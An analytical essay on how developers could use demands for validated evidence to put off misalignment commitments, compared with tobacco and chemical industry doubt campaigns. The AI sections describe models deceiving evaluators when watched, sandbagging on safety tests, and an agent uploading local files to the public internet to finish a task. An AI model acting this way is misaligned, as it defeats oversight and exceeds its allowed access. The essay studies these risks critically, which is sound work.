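# Demands for Rigorous Validation as a Way to Defer AI Developers' Misalignment Commitments

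## Conditional commitments and the evidence that triggers them

A conditional commitment is a promise of the form "if we find X, we will do Y". Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have published many of them. Most concern dangers that a future model might bring, such as the ability to coach an amateur through making a biological weapon. A few concern misalignment, in which a model pursues aims, or acts in ways, that its developer did not intend and would not accept. Such a promise requires little of a company until someone finds X. Whether the company must then act depends largely on how good the evidence has to be, which most of the published promises leave vague. If the company asks for rigorous proof at that point, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it is protecting itself from an expensive mistake or stalling.

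### The parts of a commitment

In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US foreign-policy think tank, Holden Karnofsky described "if-then commitments", an idea he had helped to develop the year before. Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, and it will delay release or further development if it needs time to put them there. The term is still in use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment with more than 100 expert advisers, includes it in its glossary.

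He discussed at length the example of a model that could replace a human adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The trigger is a finding that the model can advise a malicious person so well that he would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then release the model only in settings where a determined user reliably fails to get such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

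A developer must test whether the trigger has been met before it acts, and this is difficult. The ideal experiment would give determined amateurs some money, basic equipment and the model, ask them to make a weapon, and compare their success with that of a group without the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes, such as laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a safer organism, or sets of questions about biology and chemistry, which were the usual choice when Karnofsky wrote. The questions are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is very unlikely to be a competent weapons adviser, but a good score is much weaker evidence that a model is one.

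Karnofsky also pointed out that tests can err in either direction. A model may look harmless until somebody words the request differently, trains it a little further or gives it better tools. Another may look dangerous because it has memorised similar problems from its training data. He proposed a buffer, so that the company acts when tests suggest the capability is near instead of waiting until it is clearly there. The buffer sets how much proof is required and favours acting early.

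A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Under OpenAI's version, the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of company leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs, senior leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. Other developers have similar documents under other names.

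The fullest side-by-side comparison of these documents is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In the December 2025 edition, METR counted twelve companies with a framework. Nine of them set capability thresholds, nine stated conditions for halting a release, and eight stated conditions for halting development. Parts of that count are now out of date. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development when safety measures are inadequate, according to the updated text of *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its own framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

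In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework scored 34 percent and the median was 18 percent. They found phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as large as pausing development, and often could not tell who had the final say. The scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. The researchers also acknowledge that some vagueness is pragmatic while the science is young. But the wording has begun to matter in law, because California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is not yet clear exactly what would count as a violation.

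### Why misalignment makes a harder trigger

Most triggers are based on what a model can do. The most common in METR's comparison are helping with biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and automating AI research. These triggers are practical because a model tends to demonstrate an ability when asked. If a model breaks into a well-defended test system, the remaining question is how far the result applies outside the test. Such triggers do take effect. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber ability, meaning that with the right tools it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI accepted that the model therefore required stronger safeguards.

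Misalignment concerns what a model would do given the chance, and few frameworks have a trigger for it. Only three of the twelve in METR's comparison list misalignment or loss of control among the risks they cover. Google DeepMind has two levels for "instrumental reasoning", which it labels illustrative, but they are based on abilities: roughly, whether a model understands its own situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, to get around human oversight. xAI does set a threshold for behaviour. It will release a model only if the model is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares answers to neutral questions with answers under pressure to lie. Anyone can check that threshold, but a model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass. OpenAI listed "sandbagging" (underperforming on safety tests) and the undermining of safeguards as research topics, outside the categories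 that carry thresholds. One of its two stated grounds for listing a topic this way was that it needed more research before anyone could measure it rigorously.

OpenAI's framework provides for safeguards against misalignment, but a cyber threshold triggers them, as a critic complained in a 2025 forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Fortune (2026) later reported a dispute over whether one of the company's models had already met that threshold.

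There is a decent reason for the scarcity. A developer can observe what a model writes and does but must infer its aims. That inference is weakest where it matters most, since a misaligned model might behave well because someone is watching. METR lists this possibility as "deceptive alignment". One would expect good conduct in a test both from an aligned model and from a misaligned one that had worked out it was being tested, so such conduct does little to distinguish them.

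Tests miss problems even where no one suspects concealment. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that an internal model, designed to work on its own for very long periods, had shown unwanted behaviour that the company's existing tests missed. OpenAI found the problem because it had limited and monitored the model's use, and it conceded that test conditions "will never perfectly match" actual use.

Bad conduct can be ambiguous too. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes an April 2026 incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) had to complete a workbook together using only local files. They struggled to share files, so one agent uploaded them to the public internet and sent the others a link. OpenAI disclosed this as misalignment, and it fits the definition above. Someone less inclined to alarm could call it a clumsy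 workaround by a system trying to complete its task.

### Evidence from inside the model

Because a model's behaviour is unreliable evidence, some researchers try to read its internal computations as well as its outputs. This work is called interpretability, and one example is a probe that flags deception.

A language model produces long lists of numbers at every stage of processing text. To build a probe, researchers record these numbers while the model answers some questions honestly and others, on instruction, falsely. They then fit a simple formula, the probe, that separates the honest answers from the false ones. The probe gives each new conversation a score, and a score above some cutoff raises a flag. This method does not depend on the model's own account of itself, but a good fit does not reveal what the probe detects. It may detect deception. It may instead detect an instruction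 to lie, and so miss a model that misleads its developer unprompted, or detect any talk of dishonesty, and so flag a detective story.

Validation means showing that a method measures what it is meant to measure, with known error rates. A misalignment detector can make two kinds of error. It can flag a sound model, which is a false alarm, or pass a misaligned one, which is a miss. Lowering the cutoff for flagging catches more deception but also flags more honest conversations. Whether a detector is accurate enough is therefore not a purely technical question. Somebody has to choose which error to tolerate more of, and that choice is part of the validation bar, the standard that a method or finding must meet before anyone has to act on it.

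When the evidence falls short of the bar, or people cannot agree whether it does, the outcome depends on the burden of proof and the default. The burden of proof is the duty to produce convincing evidence, and whoever bears it loses when the evidence is unclear. The default is what happens while the evidence remains unclear. If a developer has promised only to act "if we find X", work on the model continues by default, and the burden falls on whoever thinks something is wrong.

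Drafters can shift that burden through their choice of words. In the frameworks that METR excerpts, Amazon promises safeguards "when evaluations demonstrate" that a model has crossed a threshold, so the developer is free to continue while there is doubt. Google DeepMind's illustrative levels for misalignment apply when the company "cannot rule out" that a model could significantly undermine human control, so doubt is enough to reach the level. A safety case puts even more of the burden on the developer, who has to make a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

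Suppose a developer promises to pause training "if validated evidence shows that a model is deceiving us". Some months later, a probe flags the company's newest model for possible deception in a tenth of its conversations with staff. The safety team wants to pause, but other managers correctly reply that nobody has measured the probe's error rates on this model. The company never defined "validated", which could mean peer review, replication by an outside laboratory, a false-alarm rate below some figure, or just the chief executive's agreement. Training continues by default, and the company can keep going for as long as the argument lasts without breaking its promise.

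### Daubert screening

For a century, US courts have set written standards for how good technical evidence must be before they admit it. In 1923 an appeals court upheld the exclusion of polygraph evidence because the method had not gained "general acceptance" among scientists, and most courts adopted that test. The Supreme Court replaced it for federal courts in 1993 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, one of the lawsuits over whether the anti-nausea drug Bendectin caused birth defects.

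Since then the trial judge has been the gatekeeper. When one side objects to the other's expert, the judge reviews the testimony before a jury hears it and asks whether it is relevant and reliable. By "reliable" the Court meant what scientists call valid. It named several factors for judges to consider:

- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and whether anyone has;
- whether it has been through peer review and publication;
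- its known or potential rate of error;
- whether standards exist to control how people use it;
- how far the relevant scientists generally accept it.

The Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2011), a guide for judges, lists the first four factors and adds that general acceptance is still one. The corresponding chapter of the next edition, the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), lists all five together. No single factor is decisive, and the Court called the inquiry flexible.

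The side offering the expert must show that it is more likely than not that the expert used a sound method and applied it soundly. It need not show that the conclusion is correct. Since a 2023 amendment to the underlying rule, judges have also had to check that experts do not claim more than their method supports. Chief Justice Rehnquist disagreed with this part of the 1993 ruling, objecting that it would oblige judges to become "amateur scientists".

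Failing the screen can end a lawsuit. In a suit over a harmful product, the injured person usually needs an expert to show that the product caused the injury. If the judge excludes that expert and there is no other, the judge typically grants summary judgment, a ruling for the defendant without a trial. The injured person also doesn't get a second attempt with a better expert. In *Weisgram v. Marley* (2000), the plaintiffs won before a jury, but an appeals court held that the trial judge should not have admitted their experts, and the Supreme Court refused them a new trial.

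So a screen of this type gives weak evidence no weight. Margaret Berger, who wrote the chapter on expert testimony in the 2011 manual, worried about judges applying such a screen study by study. She found that some disregard any study that cannot prove causation by itself, whereas bodies such as the International Agency for Research on Cancer weigh all the studies together. Her concern also applies to misalignment, where the evidence is likely to consist of partial signs, such as a probe score, an odd test result or an incident log, and no single item may meet a demanding standard.

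The analogy with courts breaks down over who decides. In court, the gatekeeper is a judge with no stake in the outcome, who must apply criteria that both sides know in advance. A developer with a conditional commitment typically writes the promise, runs the test and judges the result itself. The disclosure procedure that OpenAI announced in September 2026 follows that pattern. The Indian Express reported that researchers bring suspected misalignment incidents to the company's senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further. OpenAI said at the time that no industry-wide framework set explicit standards for disclosing such incidents. It said it hoped to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators.

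## The case that demands for proof are used to delay: tobacco and chemicals

A company that judges the evidence against its own product has an incentive to ask for more. Some historians and public-health researchers hold that companies have acted on this incentive since the 1950s, and that calls for better science have been among their most effective ways to delay regulation. Their evidence comes mostly from tobacco and industrial chemicals, where lawsuits have made public internal documents that outsiders seldom see.

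David Michaels, an epidemiologist, headed the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace exposure limits, from 2009 to 2017. In *Science for Sale*, Michaels (2020) accuses whole industries of "disingenuously demanding proof over precaution". Gilbert (2009), in a review of Michaels's earlier book *Doubt Is Their Product*, summarizes its argument that business interests press to have "every tiny bit of uncertainty explored" before anyone makes a decision. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, follows a few prominent physicists who disputed the evidence on tobacco and later on acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. They argue that dislike of regulation motivated these men at least as much as money did.

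The argument is that a company can delay regulation by keeping the question of harm open. A product already on the market stays there until somebody acts, and a regulator usually has to show harm first, so the company doesn't need to prove its product safe or even persuade most scientists. Keeping the question open is much easier, because every study has gaps and the company can always name another study that would fill one. Each request is often reasonable on its own, since animals differ from people and workers in one factory may differ from workers in another. But each study takes years, sales continue in the meantime, and nobody has set in advance how many studies are enough.

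Manufactured doubt is uncertainty that an interested party creates or exaggerates to postpone action. The AI researcher Stephen Casper and co-authors have drawn the parallel with AI policy. Accusing someone of manufacturing doubt is a claim about motive, and a late regulation does not establish motive. The early evidence may have been poor, or the officials slow. Internal documents are better evidence of motive, and the tobacco companies left by far the most of them.

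### Holding the line on smoking

*Conspiring to Fight Science* recounts that the heads of almost all the big American cigarette makers met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. The popular press had begun to report the evidence against smoking, and the executives turned to public relations. Within weeks they had set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which they presented as a funder of independent research into whether smoking caused lung cancer. Lisa Bero, who has studied the industry's papers for decades, reviewed them for the European Environment Agency in *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*. She reports that documents from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson show the committee's real purpose was to convince the public that nobody had proved smoking was hazardous.

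The most quoted of these papers is a Brown & Williamson memo from 1969. "Doubt is our product," wrote its author, who called doubt the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. *Smoking and Health Proposal*, a page on SourceWatch, a wiki about corporate public relations, gives context that people who quote the line tend to omit. The memo was a plan for cigarette advertisements with added defensive text. Its author expected a public controversy to create an opening to put across "the real facts about smoking and health", and so may have thought the facts favoured the company, or wanted to sound that way. The memo is good evidence that the company wanted the public to doubt, but it contains no plan to change what scientists or regulators count as proof.

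A second memo comes closer to that. In 1972 Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, told its president that the industry had relied on one strategy for nearly twenty years. SourceWatch quotes him describing it as a "holding strategy" of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Another element was to encourage objective scientific research "as the only way to resolve the question of health hazard". By his account, then, calling for more research was part of the holding strategy.

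The US government cited Panzer's memo in its 1999 racketeering suit against the cigarette companies. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* found for the government on two counts. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, Judge Gladys Kessler imposed only minor sanctions and complained that an appeals court had prevented her from going further. Philip Morris and its parent company Altria appealed, saying that the law and the evidence did not support the ruling, but the appeals court upheld most of it in 2009.

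*Tobacco in Australia*, a reference work on tobacco control, describes how recipients of industry money have defended industry-funded research by arguing that the quality of the work is what matters, that peer review protects it, and that disclosure lets readers judge for themselves. It also describes a research foundation that three tobacco companies set up in Australia in 1970. The continuing work of the foundation's scientists was supposed to show that the question of whether smoking caused disease was unresolved. In 1988, however, all the members of its scientific advisory committee wrote to the *Medical Journal of Australia* to say they agreed that smoking caused disease.

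### Philip Morris and "sound science"

By the 1980s few people outside the tobacco industry still disputed that smoking harmed smokers, and the dispute had moved to secondhand smoke. In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama reported that non-smoking women had more lung cancer if their husbands smoked. The US Surgeon General and the National Academy of Sciences both concluded in 1986 that secondhand smoke caused disease, and in 1992 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) classed it as a human carcinogen. These findings were in some ways worse for the companies than the earlier ones about smokers, because they gave governments a reason to ban smoking in offices and restaurants.

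The EPA's assessment came out two and a half years later than it might have. Landman and Glantz (2009), in *Tobacco Industry Efforts to Undermine Policy-Relevant Research*, attribute the delay to political and administrative tactics that Philip Morris designed and a friendly congressman helped carry out. The company called this putting "sand in the gears". Glantz is not a neutral witness, because the industry had targeted him, but he and Landman worked from about 500 internal documents. In Bero's account of the same episode, some of the industry's criticisms of the study selection, statistics and exposure measurement were valid, and the EPA improved the report in response. Bero thinks the volume of comments probably also delayed it.

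Philip Morris then went further than criticising particular studies. The main account, Ong and Glantz's *Constructing “Sound Science” and “Good Epidemiology”* (2001), is based on documents from the company, its lawyers and its public relations firms. It describes a programme with an American part and a European part.

In the United States, Philip Morris wanted a coalition that would denounce "junk science" in general, so that its complaints about secondhand smoke would look like part of a wider concern. It hired the public relations firm APCO Associates to help create The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition (TASSC), preferring a new firm because its usual one had drawn press attention for organising a smokers' rights group. APCO tested the coalition's themes in opinion surveys and chose launch locations partly by whether they were in states that mattered to Philip Morris. *Internal documents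 reveal tobacco industry strategy to undermine unwelcome research*, the University of California, San Francisco's summary of the paper, says that TASSC was meant to look like a grassroots organisation of scientists and policymakers. Philip Morris also recruited other industries facing regulatory trouble, which further hid its role and broadened the coalition's base.

In Europe the company needed a different approach, because smoking in public was not yet restricted there and the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) was running a large study of secondhand smoke and lung cancer. Philip Morris took up guidelines called "good epidemiology practices", which the Chemical Manufacturers Association, a US trade group, had first proposed. Drug trials and laboratories already followed codes of good practice, and epidemiologists had reason to want one. Philip Morris sought to modify the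 guidelines to include a minimum effect size, below which a study could not establish a health risk, and to set that minimum above any effect researchers had found for secondhand smoke.

Philip Morris then looked for respectable sponsors. Between 1994 and 2000, seemingly independent seminars on the guidelines took place in the United States, Britain, continental Europe and China, and the documents connect Philip Morris to all of them. Federal Focus did much of the organising. It was run by Thorne Auchter, who had headed OSHA under President Reagan, and Jim Tozzi, a former White House budget official. Philip Morris helped screen the experts they enlisted. The first conference admitted only trusted scientists, and a later one in London brought in British American Tobacco and other companies. The programme cost about $300,000 in 1997, a small sum for a company of that size.

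Ong and Glantz argue that Philip Morris went beyond creating doubt to "attempting to change the scientific standards of proof". The company documents they cite support a claim about intent, which is rare. Another company document offers weaker evidence of the same intent. SourceWatch's *GEP (SGDoc 1998)* describes a note in which Helmut Reif, a Philip Morris director in Switzerland, was lukewarm about the guidelines but thought they might let the company's consulting scientists raise a credible objection to any adverse study. SourceWatch is a wiki hostile to the industry, but if its paraphrase is accurate, at least one person inside the company valued the guidelines chiefly as a means of objecting.

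The guidelines that Federal Focus eventually published had much in common with the ordinary principles of good epidemiology. The problem was how the sponsor intended to use them. A careful researcher who had not seen the company's files would have found little to object to.

### A relative risk of two

The minimum effect size is the clearest example of a validation standard that an interested party set just too high to meet. Epidemiologists often express an effect as a relative risk, the rate of a disease among exposed people divided by the rate among everyone else. A relative risk of 1 means no difference, and 2 means exposure doubles the rate. The tobacco campaign is usually associated with a minimum of 2, a figure the industry's sympathisers openly argued for.

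The relative risks for secondhand smoke are far below 2. IARC's 1998 European study found a relative risk of lung cancer of 1.16 for non-smokers married to smokers and 1.17 for non-smokers exposed at work, increases of 16 and 17 percent. Neither result was statistically significant by itself, so the case depended on many studies that also found an increased risk. A rule that discarded every relative risk below 2 would have discarded nearly all of them. Repeating the studies or making them larger would not have helped, because that would only have measured the same small effect more precisely.

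A small relative risk can still mean many deaths. Take a million non-smokers, of whom 30 percent live or work with smoke. Suppose that the unexposed develop some disease at a rate of 1 in 1,000 over a given period, and that the relative risk is 1.25. The 700,000 unexposed people have 700 cases. The 300,000 exposed people would have had 300 cases without the smoke, and with it they have 375. The total is 1,075 cases, of which exposure caused 75, or about 7 percent. In general, if p is the share of people exposed and RR the relative risk, the share of all cases due to exposure is

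p(RR − 1) ÷ [1 + p(RR − 1)]

which here gives 0.075 ÷ 1.075. Under a threshold of 2 the effect counts as unproven and the 75 cases count as none. An exposure that fell just short of the threshold would do far more harm: with the same 30 percent exposed, it could cause 23 percent of all cases and still fail the test.

A small increase in risk can cause many deaths when the disease is common. In 1990 Glantz and a colleague estimated that secondhand smoke killed 53,000 American non-smokers a year, 37,000 of them from heart disease. The argument that small relative risks should be dismissed was also applied to active smoking. In 1998 Robert Levy and Rosalind Marimont, writing in a magazine of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, rejected more than a third of the 400,000 deaths a year that officials attributed to smoking, because they considered relative risks below 2 too small to count.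 The American Council on Science and Health's *A Critical Assessment of “Lies, Damned Lies, & 400,000 Smoking-Related Deaths”* (1999) called the claim erroneous. The council did not always side with the anti-smoking movement, and its president later defended a researcher whose paper had found little harm from secondhand smoke.

The threshold of 2 has a respectable basis, which is part of why it was useful. Small relative risks are easier to produce by mistake. If people who live with smokers also eat worse, diet alone might account for an increase of 16 percent, but it could hardly account for the very large increase in lung cancer among smokers themselves. The number 2 also has a particular meaning in court. Among exposed people who fall ill, the share whose illness is due to the exposure is (RR − 1) ÷ RR, which exceeds one half when the relative risk exceeds 2. A plaintiff who must show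 that a product more likely than not caused his illness may therefore need a relative risk above 2, as the federal appeals court that reheard the *Daubert* case in 1995 reasoned. A regulator, however, asks whether the exposure causes illness in the population at all. The threshold is not principled when applied to that question, though its use in court makes it look so.

Industry witnesses also made this argument in lawsuits. In *Challenging the epidemiologic evidence on passive smoking*, Francis, Shea and Samet reviewed the testimony of tobacco companies' experts in secondhand smoke cases and found that low relative risks, or "weak effects", were a recurring theme.

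### The Japanese spousal study

Hirayama's study was a particular problem for the companies because it was large and found that a non-smoking woman's risk of lung cancer rose with how much her husband smoked. Women married to heavy smokers had up to twice the risk of those married to non-smokers. But critics had a fair objection. Smokers tend to marry smokers, and some women who smoke tell researchers that they never have. Most of these women would be married to smokers, so their lung cancers would look like the effect of their husbands' smoke. Epidemiologists call this misclassification bias. Nobody had measured well how many Japanese women hid their smoking, so it was unclear how much of Hirayama's result the bias could explain.

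Philip Morris decided to have it measured. In *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study* (2002), Hong and Bero used 48 internal documents to reconstruct what followed. Two Japanese scientists, Eiji Yano and Jun Kagawa, had submitted a proposal in this area to the Center for Indoor Air Research, a funding body that the tobacco companies had created. In 1991 the companies decided to pay for the study directly. The industry law firm Covington & Burling managed the project, and Chris Proctor, the chief scientist of British American Tobacco, supervised the research. The edited proposal was labeled confidential legal work, which shielded it from disclosure in lawsuits.

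The companies wanted to hide their part in the study. One Philip Morris scientist wrote that Proctor would be the "behind-the-scenes" director and should not co-author anything that came out of the project. He also thought the study had a good chance of contradicting "what the apologists for Hirayama have been saying all these years". The executives believed that only a study done in Japan by Japanese investigators would be credible.

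Peter Lee, a British statistician and long-standing industry consultant, was the published paper's only listed author. Over seven drafts, he had been added as a co-author and then made sole author, while the two Japanese scientists were dropped. The paper reported on 400 married women, of whom 106 said they had never smoked. Urine tests for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, suggested that 22 of the 106 were smokers. Lee concluded that studies like Hirayama's had "little scientific basis". The paper acknowledged money from several tobacco companies but did not disclose that an industry scientist had run the study.

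Yano learned of the publication only years later, after Hong and Bero had written about it. He still had the original data, and according to Bero, he reported in 2005 that Lee's analysis had left out data that did not support misclassification, and that the full data reversed the conclusion.

The documents prove that the companies concealed their role and knew what result they hoped for. They give weaker support for the inference that the companies set out to falsify anything. Lee had told them that good data on misclassification was "just about the most important thing that needs doing", and he had a point about the science. A company can commission an answer to a real question because it expects the answer to keep a controversy alive. Bero quotes notes from a 1988 industry meeting in London that describe a plan to set up teams of scientists in key countries "to keep the controversy alive".

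### What the industry's defenders reply

Some people who doubted the evidence on secondhand smoke have never accepted this history. Gary Huber and his coauthors argued in *Regulation*, the Cato Institute's magazine, that the data did not support any definitive conclusion, that reasonable scientists could read them differently, and that such an important issue deserved the highest quality of data. A reply in the magazine called this "scientific nihilism", under which nobody could draw a conclusion until science understood every process involved in full detail. It pointed out that we know bullets kill even though we don't fully understand life and death. Landman and Glantz list Huber as a paid tobacco industry consultant. This does not make his argument wrong, but readers of the article would have wanted to know it.

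Other critics say that the pressure came from anti-tobacco campaigners. The epidemiologist Carl Phillips invited papers on threats to his field from organised political interests, expecting to hear about industry and government. In *Warning*, Phillips (2007) reports that every submission concerned anti-tobacco activists. One contributor, James Enstrom, had published a 2003 paper in the *British Medical Journal* that found little or no link between secondhand smoke and tobacco-related deaths. In *Defending legitimate epidemiologic research*, he cites two sociologists who described efforts to keep claims like his from being published. Responses to one call for papers are a poor sample, and Enstrom had taken money from the Center for Indoor Air Research. Still, campaigners can accuse an honest sceptic of manufacturing doubt, and such an accusation can shut down a legitimate question.

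Financial ties do correlate with conclusions, however. Bero and a colleague examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Only an author's ties to the tobacco industry predicted whether a review would find it harmless; the quality of the methods and peer review did not. This correlation doesn't show whether the companies changed authors' opinions or picked authors who already agreed with them.

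The companies' vocabulary remained in use after TASSC. Philip Morris International provided money to set up the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’s scientific outputs* reports that one of the foundation's grantees told a New Zealand parliamentary committee considering a ban on smoking in cars that no study had proved that smoke in a car causes disease. The evidence on secondhand smoke in general was already overwhelming, but the demand for proof had narrowed to the one setting the proposed law covered. A developer might similarly accept that a deception probe works on other models and ask for proof that it works on this one.

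### Benzene, beryllium and chromium

Few other industries have had their internal files opened as the tobacco companies did. The record for chemicals is mostly a timeline of when the evidence appeared, what further proof the industry asked for, and when the rule arrived, which leaves more room for explanations other than deliberate delay.

Benzene, a solvent and a component of petrol, shows how a standard of proof can become law. According to a 1948 review for the American Petroleum Institute, the only absolutely safe concentration was zero. In 1977 government researchers reported that workers who had used benzene to make rubber film at two Ohio sites had at least five times the usual risk of leukaemia. OSHA moved to cut the workplace limit from 10 parts per million to 1, and the petroleum institute sued. Its objection had substance, because the Ohio workers had probably breathed much more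 than 10 parts per million for part of the time, and OSHA had not estimated how many people would fall ill at 10. The agency's policy was that no level of a carcinogen is known to be safe, so the limit should be as low as industry could manage.

In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the new limit. The leading opinion held that OSHA had the burden of first showing that a significant risk existed at the current limit, though it did not need "anything approaching scientific certainty". OSHA then calculated that exposure to 10 parts per million over a working life would cause about 95 extra leukaemia deaths for every 1,000 workers. It issued its new limit in 1987, again at 1 part per million. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan, two specialists in occupational disease, later estimated that the roughly ten years of delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 leukaemia deaths, a wide range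 that reflects how uncertain the science was. The court case does not account for the whole delay, because the administration that took office in 1981 was slow to regulate.

Tightening the limit on beryllium took longer. The metal is used in nuclear weapons and aerospace parts, and its dust can cause an incurable lung disease. The US limit of 2 micrograms per cubic metre of air dated from 1949, and two scientists are said to have settled on it during a taxi ride. In 1975 OSHA proposed halving it, but the proposal lapsed after objections from producers and from the secretaries of energy and defence, who feared for the weapons supply. By the 1990s workers were developing the disease at plants that appeared to meet the limit. The industry's consultants argued that more research, on particle size for example, should come before any new limit. In 1999 the Department of Energy set a level ten times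 stricter for its own workers without waiting for that research, under a rule overseen by Michaels, then an official there. OSHA lowered its own limit in January 2017, again under Michaels, and estimated that the change would eventually prevent about 90 deaths a year.

The most prominent advocate of this reading of history is also the official who wrote two of the rules, so he knows the case unusually well and has a stake in how people tell it. The producers' conduct was less uniform than the word "delay" implies. In 2012 the main American producer and the steelworkers' union jointly proposed to OSHA the stricter level that the agency later adopted.

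The case of hexavalent chromium comes closer to documentary proof. Plating works and chromate plants expose their workers to it, and nobody disputes that inhaling it causes lung cancer. The government's research institute for workplace safety recommended a limit of 1 microgram per cubic metre in 1975, when the legal limit was 52. A union and the consumer group Public Citizen petitioned for a stricter rule in 1993 and then went to court to get it. OSHA set the limit at 5 in 2006, thirty-one years after the recommendation. That same year, Michaels and two colleagues reported that an industry group had commissioned a study of workers at four plants, that the combined data showed extra lung cancer at intermediate exposures, and that OSHA had not received the combined analysis while writing the rule. The results were published as two separate studies, in which the effect was harder to see. If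 that account is right, the industry was asking for better evidence when it already had some that OSHA lacked.

Whether chromium also causes cancer in drinking water was less settled. Egilman and Scout's *Corporate Corruption of Science* describes how industry opposed tighter standards by arguing that chromium does not cause cancer when swallowed. California had a "blue-ribbon" panel of experts consider the question. The utility company PG&E had a large stake in the panel's conclusion. It had put chromium into its cooling towers, dumped the waste water into unlined ponds, and paid $333 million to settle the lawsuit that the film *Erin Brockovich* made famous. Here too the missing evidence arrived, when a federal study in 2007 found tumours in rats and mice that had drunk chromium in their water. California adopted a limit in 2014, a court struck it down in 2017 over the cost of compliance,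 and the state adopted it again in 2024.

By the early 1980s, several studies had linked aspirin use in children with viral infections to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness. Aspirin manufacturers insisted that more reliable studies were needed to establish a causal link, even after a federal advisory committee had concluded that such children should avoid aspirin. They also funded a public service announcement saying that no medication had been "proven" to cause the syndrome, which was true in the strict sense. A warning label became compulsory in 1986, after Public Citizen sued. Reported cases had peaked at 555 in 1980, and from 1987 there were never more than 36 in a year. Some of the decline came before the label, as parents and doctors learned of the link in other ways, but a label would have cost very little at any time.

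Critics of the industry's experts have made that last point about asbestos in car brakes. The experts insisted on dose-response curves and quantitative studies of auto mechanics before anyone could draw conclusions. The critics answered that a warning requires only cause for concern, not proof of causation.

Barrow and Conrad (2006) give the chemical industry's general reply to these criticisms in *Assessing the Reliability and Credibility of Industry Science and Scientists*. They defend the credibility of company-funded research and note that government agencies rely on it for regulatory purposes. They disclose that one of them worked for Dow Chemical and the other for the industry's trade association. They argue partly on practical grounds that companies know their own products best and are often legally required to test them, so a regulator who distrusted every company study would have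 much less evidence to use. This is a reason to consider industry's science, but it doesn't answer the complaint that companies ask for more science when the existing results go against them.

### Rules that cover a whole agency

Fighting each rule separately is slow and expensive, but a general requirement on the quality of evidence applies to every rule at once. The United States adopted several such requirements from 2000 onward.

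The first was the Data Quality Act, two paragraphs that Congress attached to a long spending law in December 2000 with almost no debate. It directs federal agencies to ensure the "quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity" of the information they publish, and it lets affected people ask for corrections. Jim Tozzi, the organiser of the conferences on epidemiology practices, helped to draft it. The text does not mention tobacco, and much of it is hard to fault, since agencies do publish mistakes.

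An early use of the law resembled the problem of an unvalidated misalignment detector. In 2002 the biologist Tyrone Hayes reported that tiny concentrations of atrazine, one of the most widely used weedkillers in the United States, disrupted the hormones of male frogs. Tozzi's Center for Regulatory Effectiveness and a group of corn growers petitioned the EPA under the act, arguing that the agency could not rely on hormonal effects because it had no validated test for them. In 2003 the EPA agreed that it could not regulate on the basis of hormone disruption until it had settled on an accepted test method. That decision did not rest on any finding that atrazine was safe for frogs. The EPA was itself responsible for approving a test method and was slow to do so, although Congress had told it in 1996 to develop a screening programme. In 2007, after new studies under a protocol it had approved,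 the agency concluded that atrazine does not harm the sexual development of frogs. Hayes and others dispute that conclusion.

The act proved weaker than its opponents feared. In 2006 a federal appeals court rejected a suit by the Salt Institute, a trade group that wanted the data behind official advice on salt, and held that the act gives no one a legally enforceable right to accurate information. Petitions still take up agencies' time, but an agency's refusal is usually final.

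In a second, more ambitious attempt, Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, proposed in April 2018 that the agency should base major rules only on studies whose underlying data were available for others to check. Supporters said this would end "secret science". The studies most at risk were those linking fine soot to early death, which underlie much of US air-quality regulation. Their data include the medical histories of thousands of people to whom the researchers had promised confidentiality. It would have been hard to publish the data without breaking that promise, and the EPA could not have based major rules on the studies unless the data were available.

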